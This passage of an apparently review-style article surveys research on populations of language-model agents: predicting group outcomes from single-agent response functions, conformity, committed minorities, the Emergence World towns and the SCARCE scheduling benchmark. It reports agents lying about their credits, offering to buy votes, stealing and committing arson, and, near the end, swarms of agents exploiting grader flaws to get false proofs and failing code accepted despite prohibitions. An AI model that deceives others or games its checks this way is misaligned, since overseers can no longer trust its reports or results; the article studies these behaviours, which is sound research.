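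These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Agents that can talk might agree on a limit and save a large group that fixed strategies would ruin. They might also learn to exploit a conditional cooperator that no strategy in the original set had beaten. Willis and colleagues therefore present their results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions.

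An experimenter could restore some of this flexibility by occasionally letting models revise their strategies. If all 512 users asked for a new strategy every 100 generations, a run of 2,000 generations would need about 10,000 requests, roughly the number of strategies in the original set. But 100 such runs would need about a million requests, and the rewriting would reintroduce mutation bias.

Revision would also make it harder to check strategies in advance, which is one of the main advantages of writing them as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), opponents can read an agent's program and take it into account in later rounds. One of the prompts permits the model to mislead opponents through the program's logic or presentation, and instructs it not to mention any deception in the code.

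## Predicting the group from measurements of one agent

An experimenter can measure what the model does in each situation instead of fixing an agent's behaviour in advance with a strategy written as code. The experimenter describes a situation to one agent, for example that 60 of the 99 others cooperated in the last round, asks for its decision a few hundred times, and counts how often it cooperates. The results for all situations make up the agent's response function, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A program can then use this function to reproduce the agent's decisions and calculate what a group of such agents would do, without querying the model again.

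Measuring one agent can cost much less than simulating the group. In a group of 100, anywhere from 0 to 99 others can cooperate, so there are 100 situations to measure. At 200 queries each, that takes 20,000 queries, whereas simulating 20 runs of 100 agents over 1,000 rounds takes two million. The standard error of each estimated probability of cooperating is at most about 3.5 percentage points. The same measurements can be used to predict any number of rounds and runs, provided that agents respond only to the previous round.

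### A tipping point worked out by hand

The calculation usually relies on mean-field theory, a method from physics that treats every agent as if it faced the population's average. Let x be the share of agents that cooperated in the last round, and f(x) the measured probability that an agent cooperates after seeing that share. In a large population, the next share is simply x′ = f(x). Suppose that an invented model responds like this:

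| Share that cooperated in the last round | Chance that an agent cooperates next |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 94% |

These values come from f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(3.6 − 8x)). If 45 per cent of agents cooperate at first, cooperation rises to 50, 60, 77, 93 and 98 per cent over the next five rounds. If 35 per cent do, it falls to 31, 25, 16, 9 and 5 per cent. The tipping point is 40 per cent. A group exactly at that level would stay there, but any small deviation grows until cooperation settles near 99 or 3 per cent.

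Suppose that a share c of the population always defects, so that x′ = (1 − c)f(x). If these defectors replace 20 per cent of a cooperative population, cooperation settles at 71 per cent. If they replace 25 per cent, it starts at 74 per cent and then falls to 68, 65, 62, 60, 58, 55, 52, 47, 41, 32, 19 and 8 per cent. Cooperation collapses when the share of defectors exceeds about 22 per cent. As in the common pool game, the collapse is hard to predict from the early rounds. Removing the defectors afterwards wouldn't restore cooperation, because far fewer than 40 per cent of the remaining agents would still be cooperating.

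The calculation ignores chance, which matters in small groups. In a group of 20 that starts with 45 per cent of agents cooperating, each agent has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating next. There is a 13 per cent chance that seven or fewer will do so, which would put the group below the tipping point. With 1,000 agents, the chance of falling below it is practically zero.

Real models can have response functions of this shape. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group and asked which of two opinions they wanted to support. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed

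P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 if nobody holds it to 1 if everybody does. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias. The invented model above has β = 2 and h = 0.1.

The theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the opinion its members like less if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, which for β = 2 means below 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the less-liked opinion. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups stayed on that opinion and for which they went back to the preferred one.

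The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds. On one contested question, 35 of them converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 of them shifted the group's opinion only while they were present. The group's agents had no memory, even of their own last opinion, so the new opinion on the first question lasted only because they saw others supporting it.

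### Sharing a post on a network

In these opinion experiments, every agent sees the whole group. On a social network, agents see only their own contacts, and some have many more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether measurements of one agent can still predict the group. They placed 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B, on three kinds of network. Two had random links, with agents averaging two contacts in one and five in the other. The third had a similar average of about six, but included hubs with up to 155 contacts.

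Each simulation follows the spread of one political post. There were four posts: two against migration, one about defunding the police and one for gun rights. A simulation goes as follows:

1. A randomly chosen share of the agents, the seeds, share the post.
2. The program tells each agent that has sharing contacts how many of its contacts support the post, and asks whether it will reshare it.
3. If an agent declines, the program asks again only when more of its contacts have shared. An agent that shares can't take it back.
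4. The simulation ends when a round brings no new sharers.

To predict the result, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have done so. They made 200 queries for every m at each of 147 values of k. The probability depended on more than the fraction m/k. An agent shared at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had.

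The program may ask an agent several times, so the prediction has to combine its chances. The probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If an agent has a 10, 20 and 30 per cent chance of sharing when its first, second and third contacts share, the probability that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. The mean-field calculation starts with the seeds, computes the probability that a typical contact has shared, uses F to update that probability for agents with each number of contacts, and repeats until the values stop changing.

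In the full simulations, the model made every decision. The predictions closely matched the results, including the share of seeds a post needed to reach at least half the network. The main difference was that two posts, especially the one about the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, posts appeared to spread widely through the network with hubs from almost no seeds, whereas the full response gave tipping points of 4 to 13 per cent. Agents with ten or more contacts made up only 11 per cent of that network but carried 94 per cent of the weight in the average. Other weightings reduced the problem but did not remove it. Using the response from the largest group, with 155 contacts, was generally even worse. Every post spread from the smallest seed when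 the program applied that response by fraction, and posts hardly spread at all when it applied the response by count.

No general correction factor would fix this, because the predictions can be too low or too high. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82 per cent of the time if it was the gun-rights post, but at most 23 per cent of the time for each of the others. On the sparsest network, where most agents have few contacts, predictions from the averaged response therefore did not include a large cascade of the gun-rights post that occurred, and they overestimated the spread of the other posts.

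Baumann and Starnini say that they expected the close match with the full simulations. The agents had no memory, and each query contained only the post and the two numbers, so f(m, k) described an agent's decision completely. The failures are more informative, because they show how easily an experimenter can leave out something that matters. The study covers only one model, one prompt and four posts.

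The measurement took about two million queries per post. A full simulation with five contacts per agent takes at most about 5,000, because the program queries each agent at most once per contact, so two million queries would be enough for about 400 simulations. But the number of situations to measure grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has. If no agent had more than 15 contacts, 24,000 queries would be enough, about as many as five simulations use. The same measurement can also be reused for any other network with the same range of contacts per agent.

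### Why a better surrogate can give a worse forecast

Researchers sometimes have only a record of an agent's past decisions and can't query the underlying model at will. They can then fit a surrogate to the record, which is a statistical model that imitates the agent and takes little compute. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested such surrogates on 9,455 published simulations in which 32 agents updated their opinions eight times. Each surrogate used a different set of inputs to predict an agent's next opinion. Itkin scored each one both on single decisions from the record and on whole simulations in which the surrogate generated every later opinion itself.

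Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of single decisions in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and test setting. On new questions, it also improved the group forecast on average. Adding earlier opinions improved predictions of single decisions in 15 of the 16 combinations, but did not detectably improve forecasts of the group's average opinion.

In one case the two scores moved in opposite directions. For Llama 3.1 8B on subjective questions, with networks unlike those in the training data, information about neighbours reduced the error on single decisions from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the error in the group's average opinion, which runs from −1 to 1, from 0.42 to 0.53. A surrogate that ignored all other agents had the largest error on single decisions (0.224) and the smallest error on the group average (0.17). Itkin picked this case after seeing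 the results because the reversal was so clear, so it shows that a reversal can happen but doesn't indicate how common reversals are.

The cause is feedback, because a surrogate running a simulation takes its own mistakes as its next inputs, whereas its inputs come from real agents when it predicts single decisions. In the invented example, suppose a surrogate underestimates cooperation by five percentage points in every situation. Its tipping point is then 45 per cent instead of 40, so it predicts that cooperation will collapse in a group that starts at 43 per cent, although the real agents would reach nearly full cooperation. Another surrogate might be wrong by ten points when most agents cooperate but exact near the tipping point, and it would predict the group's outcome correctly. The first surrogate can easily have the lower average error on single decisions, since most recorded decisions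 may come from groups that have already settled.

Itkin's mathematical argument leads to the same conclusion. Better predictions of single decisions lower an upper limit on the group error, but the actual error can still rise while staying below that limit. The limit also depends on errors summed over all agents and rounds, so in a long simulation it can be high even when the error per decision is small. Surrogates therefore need to be tested on whole groups and compared with simple alternatives. In a later test on 24 new statements, earlier opinions became useful for forecasting groups of Qwen agents once three real rounds had been observed. However, a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds did better than the network surrogate with a similar adjustment.

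A more favourable example comes from outside the laboratory. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that used a public wiki to help one another with a timed test in June 2026. The agents kept no memory between runs of the test, and the wiki's logs show what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how often these appeared among the latest 100 edits. A model with only this rule and a 26 per cent chance of creating a new page predicts that 2.8 per cent of pages attract at least 20 usernames, and the actual share was 3.1 per cent. However, the 26 per cent comes from the same logs, so the model describes this episode well but has not yet forecast another.

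### Conventions and committed minorities

If an agent's memory is short, an experimenter can measure its behaviour with every possible memory. In the naming game, Flint and colleagues gave agents two words to choose from and a memory of their last five interactions, which allows 1,365 different memories. For each memory, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, then simulated the agents using the stored probabilities. The results agreed closely with simulations that queried the models directly.

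Larger groups were more predictable, as in Tanaka's naming experiment. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and all runs with 1,000. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 70B agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

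Such conventions may not count as emergent. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the game rewards agents for matching, which is known to produce conventions, and that a word that wins every run is not a norm that could have turned out differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that agents on five models agreed from the first interaction of its own naming game because they always picked the first of the ten names listed. Flint and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling the words.

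Once a group has settled on a word, a committed minority that always uses a different word can make the group switch. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that this minority had to be larger if the established word was the one the population would normally have chosen. The required share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent across models, compared with 25 per cent in an experiment with people. Some Llama populations abandoned the less favoured word without any committed agents.

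In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reuses the stored probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For networks of 10,000 agents, the table gives the median share of the population that must be committed agents, placed at random, to overturn a word. The "favoured" word is the one that usually wins when any agent can meet any other.

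| Base model | Favoured word, everyone can meet | Favoured word, four fixed contacts | Other word, everyone can meet | Other word, four fixed contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions are easier to overturn when agents have only a few fixed contacts, but Llama's favoured words become harder to overturn. The position of the committed agents matters even more. On a network with strong hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts. When agents have more than two words to choose from, an attack can also move them to an intermediate convention first. Passaro and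 colleagues cite *Indirect tipping*, another 2026 study by Flint and others, as showing that this changes how many committed agents an attack needs.

These shares don't apply directly to cooperation. Everyone in the naming game gains by matching the majority, but a defector in a social dilemma gains by departing from it. A smaller share of defectors may therefore be enough to end cooperation in a group, unless its members punish defectors.

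The network results also show that a complete response function is not always enough to predict the group's behaviour. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" could all meet, they settled on "she" in every run. When each had four fixed contacts, they settled on "he" in 95 per cent of runs, even though their response function was the same. Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young" never reached agreement in large populations where everyone could meet, but always did with four fixed contacts. This agreement disappeared when the program kept reshuffling the contacts. Agents that stay neighbours develop similar memories, which a calculation based on averages leaves out.

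### When the shortcut works

Predicting the group from one agent works when the measurements include everything an agent responds to and the calculation includes who interacts with whom. An experimenter can test the first condition by varying one detail of the prompt at a time, such as the order of the options or the size of the group, and checking whether the probabilities change. A few full simulations can then test the whole prediction, preferably near the tipping point, where small errors affect the predicted outcome most.

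The first condition quickly becomes harder to meet as agents remember more. In the naming game, extending the memory from five interactions to ten raises the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Agents that remember conversations have no fixed list of possible situations. A tester could summarise their history in a few numbers, but would then have to show that nothing else in the history affects their decisions.

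The donor game is a poor fit for the same reason. If each of the three gifts in a recipient's record is rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, there are 1,331 possible records. Querying one strategy once on each record takes about nine times as many calls as the 144 donations in a generation, even before varying the round and the agents' holdings. Measuring strategies would take fewer calls than running the game only if many agents shared a few strategies. With 1,000 agents, a generation needs 12,000 donation decisions, while measuring 12 strategies in 50 well-chosen situations, ten times each, needs 6,000 calls.

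The measurements would still not cover the newcomers' strategies. Each generation rewrites the strategies it inherits, so the response function changes, and measurements of the old strategies can't be used to predict what the new ones will do. The experimenter has to either keep generating new strategies with the model and measuring them, or measure how the model rewrites strategies as carefully as how it plays them.

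## Agent societies that run for days or weeks

Once an agent has weeks of memories, measuring its responses in advance is impractical, so some researchers instead run whole societies of such agents. The agents keep diaries, use money, vote and choose from more than a hundred possible actions.

Two earlier simulations, Smallville and Project Sid, set the pattern. Each agent in Smallville kept a record of its experiences and regularly drew general conclusions from it. Project Sid's agents took on specialised roles in Minecraft and spread a religion. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine feature, describes a much longer project called AI Village. By June 2026, its 15 agents had worked together for four hours a day across 435 days. AI Village is not a controlled experiment, and Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of the organisation that runs it, compares it to an ecosystem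 that an anthropologist can study.

Akkil and colleagues wanted to compare models under controlled conditions over a long run. They liken most evaluations to exams, with a single task, a tidy environment and a score within hours. Deployed agents may work for months, and a small bias in how an agent uses its tools or takes risks can compound through its memory and other agents' reactions. Akkil and colleagues expect coalitions, systems of government and bad influences between models to appear only over time. If they are right, repeating a 12-round game can't reveal these effects, no matter how many times it is run.

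### Five towns, 15 days

Emergence World, which the New York company Emergence AI presented in May 2026, is a simulated town with more than 40 locations. Its ten agents act through over 120 tools, which are commands such as walking somewhere, sending a message or publishing a blog post. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research. The town follows New York time and weather, and agents can read real news. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships.

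Agents lose energy constantly and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days, the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give credits away or steal them. Any agent can propose laws, new tools, new residents or the removal of existing residents, and a proposal passes if 70 per cent of the agents support it.

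Akkil and colleagues ran five towns in parallel for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single base model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The crime figures below come from the company announcement in which they first described the results, and the rest come from their later paper.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
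|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

Crime rates did not predict which agents survived. Grok's agents attacked and robbed one another from the first evening and were all dead after about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive, and they died within a week. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes, and all of them survived.

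The towns also governed themselves differently. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour, although the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. But the voting rules may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author support it, so opponents who come to the town hall later may never get to vote. The mixed town voted most often but came close to deadlock, and GPT-5-mini's agents never voted.

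Survival, crime and voting are three of the study's 11 indicators. The others cover how many places and tools the agents use, how much they publish, their relationships, the distribution and flow of credits, new constitutional articles, deception, and tools that the agents invent. Several of these rise with activity, regardless of its results. The mixed town came first for places visited, tools used, posts published and credits transferred, even though seven of its ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues sensibly don't combine the indicators into one score, but it is hard to say how far any town fell short because there is no best possible outcome to compare against.

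The agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but the town had 18 confirmed cases on the deception indicator. Its agents repeatedly told others that they had no credits left and would shut down, while the town's ledger showed that they still had some. The count overstates how often this happened, because the same plea sent to five agents counts as five cases.

To find these cases, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 logged actions, then checked every deception it reported against the ledger and other records. In the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 reports. Seven were wrong, including some in which an agent had truthfully accused another of theft or arson, and nine could not be checked. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five to pay another agent to harm a third, but the records from all five towns confirm only two traded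 votes and no completed bribes.

### What the agents were told

Some of the crime may not count as emergent, because the agents' instructions encouraged it. Every agent has a need called "influence", and its prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions are to use "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and the intelligence specialist's include "Take what you can". Akkil and colleagues say they included tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas.

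These prompts were almost the same in every town, so they can't explain why Claude's agents committed no crimes and Gemini's committed hundreds. But the amount of crime is a poor guide to what agents would do without such encouragement. The towns also differed in other ways besides the model. Each prompt names the agent's model, and the Grok agents used a version without extended reasoning.

The same doubt applies to the best example of constructive behaviour. On day 12, Lovely, a Claude agent in the mixed town, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions by residents. The analysis cited four earlier papers from the simulation, one of them by the town's other Claude agent, and recorded four predictions to check later. Lovely also built a monument to agents that had died. Work that builds on earlier work takes time to develop, so this is good evidence that long runs are useful. However,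 the prompt calls scientific exploration the town's "richest calling", blog posts raise an agent's influence, and Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history.

All six authors work for the company that built the platform. They ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same, but they don't say how many times, and they publish figures for only one run per town, which they consider representative. Some of the counts are inconsistent. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, but another passage gives 56.

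Akkil and colleagues used the companies' cheaper models because ten agents running for 15 days need so many calls. They have announced a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4.

### Changed behaviour in the mixed town

To show that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, Akkil and colleagues compare how often each model's agents broke the rules in the mixed town and in the town where they were among themselves:

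| Base model | Share of actions that broke rules, own town | Share of actions that broke rules, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Kade was the only one of Claude's agents to commit offences in the mixed town, and its three offences belonged to a single episode. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice. On day ten, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The announcement emphasises these offences as a turn to intimidation and theft by Claude's agents.

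Kade had the same role in the Claude town and committed no offences in 1,826 actions there, compared with three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If every action in either town had been equally likely to be an offence, all three would have fallen in the mixed town one time in three, so the counts alone are very weak evidence that Kade had changed. The circumstances are more informative, since nobody in the Claude town had burned down Kade's home. Kade may have had the same tendency to retaliate in both towns but a reason to do so in only one. An experimenter could test this far more cheaply by giving a single Claude agent a scripted neighbour that commits arson.

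The change in Grok's agents is much larger, but their roles differ between the two towns. The figure for Grok's own town covers all ten roles, but Grok ran only the agent scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, both involved in the violence on the Grok town's first evening, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns, which the published logs should allow. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the tenfold drop came from calmer neighbours.

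Akkil told Shaastra that behaviour spreads between agents. An agent that gets a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread the same way. Imitation would explain this, but so would an event that affects everyone in the same place, such as a party or a quarrel. Shuffling the times of the hugs among agents at the same location would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether one week would have been enough

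According to Akkil and colleagues, the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and the kind of outcome each would reach was essentially fixed by then. This seems to conflict with their argument that important behaviour takes weeks to appear. If outcomes are fixed that early, testers could stop after a week and use the resources saved for more runs.

The claim is true but unhelpful for the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns. All their agents were dead by the end of the week, so an observer would have seen the outcome rather than predicted it. The Gemini town supports the claim better. Its crimes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout, so the first week was a good guide to the second.

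The mixed town is an exception. Its crimes rose steeply until day 11 and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the announcement gives the simpler explanation that seven of them died. A one-week test would have shown the rise in crime but ended before the town collapsed.

A one-week test would also have missed the deception in the Claude town. The classifier flagged no violations there in the first nine days, then 29 from day 10 to the end. Those 29 include 11 cases in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had announced, and all 18 confirmed false pleas for credits.

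The first week was enough to tell the five towns apart, but nothing in it pointed to an important later development in two of the three towns that lasted longer. The claim is also hard to test because the outcome categories are loose. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as losing more than half the agents before day 15. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet that definition, but are labelled "dysfunction" and "complexity" respectively.

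To test directly whether the first week settles the outcome, an experimenter could copy a town's complete state at the end of day seven and run the second week ten times from there. If all ten runs ended alike, the first week would have settled the outcome. This would take 80 simulated days, compared with 150 for ten full runs. The platform already saves its state continuously, and the experimenter could switch off the live news so that every run faced the same conditions.

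### Coding agents that share one machine

Kumar and colleagues raise a different objection to games and simulated societies. In most of them, the agents' whole task is to interact with others, and the designers set the payoffs. Their system, SCARCE, from October 2026, gives agents real work, and conflict arises because the agents need the same machine. They chose a controlled experiment because reconstructing an incident afterwards can't show when informal rules form or what sustains them.

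Five agents each have to rebuild a different program after seeing only its documentation and a version they can run but not read. The best model on the public leaderboard fully solved 4.5 per cent of these tasks. An agent can learn what its program does only by running it, and only one agent can use the machine at a time. Each agent has 25 minutes per task and a budget of 1,000 credits. Time spent waiting in the queue counts towards the 25 minutes, but time spent negotiating doesn't.

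Before each turn on the machine, the agents go through four steps:

1. Each agent states which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how much it bids.
2. Each gives its reasons.
3. Agents can send one another private messages.
4. Each submits a ballot with its preferred order, and a program combines the ballots into a schedule.

After each of up to four tasks, the agents learn how well they did and write a report on their work and negotiations. They are instructed in the prompt to decide mainly by price, so they came up with any other lasting rule themselves.

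Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 trajectories, or records of agents' work and negotiations, from eight models. To build their list of 21 behaviours, they had a language model propose over 30 categories, then removed or merged some by hand. Three other language models assigned rounds of negotiation to the categories. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each of five behaviours appeared during a single task.

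| Base model | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
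| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The large recent models negotiated by building relationships, while the others mostly relied on familiar scheduling rules. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent but small model, showed none of the first four behaviours, so being recent is not enough. Extra reasoning did not produce these behaviours in the small models either.

Kumar and colleagues call a rule or commitment an emergent institution if the agents devise it themselves and it outlasts the round in which they made it. For example, one agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. One agent reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" and kept an earlier promise to its own disadvantage.

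Such arrangements can also harm outsiders. Two agents that take turns going first resemble companies that take turns winning contracts. In up to 6 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, coalition members favoured one another over agents with equally good claims. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents with institutions get more work done than agents under a central scheduler.

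GLM-5.3 returned favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent when it could remember earlier rounds, and did neither when its memory lasted only one round. The results with memory are identical to those for a single task, so they don't support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that memory has to last from one task to the next. Agents apparently need to remember earlier rounds, but coalitions can form within 25 minutes of working time.

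Other behaviour did take several tasks to appear. In a version with unequal deadlines, GLM-5.3 agents that were short of time bid far more than the others in the first task (101 credits against 46) and the second (131 against 39). The pattern reversed in the third task, at 70 against 225, and in the fourth the two groups bid about the same. Kumar and colleagues suspect that agents had learned to recognise when too little time was left to be worth paying for. A test that ended after two tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion about how agents respond to pressure.

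An early advantage also faded. One GLM-5.3 agent that started with 500 extra credits won first place in 45 per cent of the rounds it entered while it had most of its money, but in only 11 per cent after it had spent more than two thirds of it. Overall, it won 34 per cent of its rounds, compared with the 20 per cent expected if all five agents won equally often.

Friendly arrangements also tended to break down into bidding wars late in a run. This looks like the erosion of cooperation that a long-term benchmark is meant to find, though the design may be partly responsible. The report after each task encourages agents to drop any strategy that did not complete it, and agents complete these tasks so rarely that this would apply to almost every strategy. Running a version without this encouragement could show whether the arrangements break down anyway.

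### What the longer simulations cost

Akkil and colleagues don't report what their towns cost, but the number of actions allows a rough estimate. Agents in the five towns took an average of about 14,000 actions per town. They use one tool at a time, so an average town needs at least that many model calls, over nine times as many as a run of the donor game. Each call also costs more than one in the donor game, because the prompt includes the agent's memories, relationships, needs and surroundings. Assuming, as a guess, that each call costs ten times what Vallinder and Hughes paid per call for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average town would cost about $960, enough for 94 runs of the donor game. Towns whose agents survive would cost more than the average.

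Thirty such towns would cost about $29,000, which is a lot for an academic group but not for an AI company. Each run takes 15 days regardless of budget, because the town follows New York's clock. Running the towns in parallel would save time, but they would all see the same news and weather, so one major news story could affect every run. Running them one after another would avoid this but take over a year.

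SCARCE is much quicker, with four tasks taking at most 100 minutes of working time, plus the negotiations. The coding work is still expensive, so Kumar and colleagues used mainly GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna for the experiments that varied budgets, deadlines and memory. The study is also smaller than it looks from its 1,500 trajectories. If a trajectory is one agent's work on one task, a full run produces 20, so the total amounts to about 75 full runs, or a larger number of runs if many were shorter. These are divided among eight models and several conditions.

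The greatest difference is how easily an experimenter can change one condition and run the system again. In the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes could shorten the record of past gifts, rerun the game and measure the effect on cooperation. SCARCE allows the same kind of test, as the experiment on memory shows. In Emergence World, the GPT-5-mini agents may have died because they misjudged their energy, never found the right tools or failed to win credits from one another. Separating these explanations would take several new versions of the town, each run enough times to rule out chance. In a repeat of the original study, the agents would also see different news, and the models might be different if the companies had withdrawn the old ones.

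## From an incident to a controlled test: how rule-breaking spreads

Large simulations sometimes produce a group effect that nobody set out to study. Researchers can then look for the few factors that caused it and recreate them in a test small enough to repeat while changing one factor at a time. This happened in late 2026 with reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Reward hacking differs from stinginess in a donor game, but it raises a similar question about whether agents that follow a rule when alone still follow it in a group.

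### A flaw in the grader

In September 2026, Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they had set out to see how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, to which the program added every proof the grader accepted. Their prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would earn no credit. The first agent to solve a problem removed it from the pool permanently.

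In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent that was stuck found a way to make the grader accept a false proof. The library published the proof like any other, and agents looking for good techniques learned the trick from it. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had used the trick to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation and five more joined after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. The cheats made up 14 per cent of the swarm but 37 per cent of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, and more might have joined if the problems had lasted longer. The objectors audited the library, warned others, staged a boycott and sent complaints to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to dispute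 a claim or remove a false proof.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but repeating the same set-up can't separate the causes. Agents could learn from the library both a working method and the fact that the grader accepted it, while those who stayed honest were at a disadvantage in the race for problems. One agent that started cheating reasoned that the threat in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up after cheats had repeatedly beaten them to a problem. These are the agents' own explanations, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour.

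### One faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated several of these causes in 17 experiments. Each agent gets a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct solution fails it. The instructions forbid agents to bypass tests or write code that singles out the test inputs. If the task is impossible, agents should abort and explain why. A program flags code that seems to break the rules, and language models check every flag without knowing which condition the code came from.

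Vaid registered the design, sample size and predictions of each experiment before running it. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about 80 per cent of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are for that model unless another is named.

When agents worked alone, 4 of 60 (7 per cent) cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their members' code. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33 per cent) cheated.

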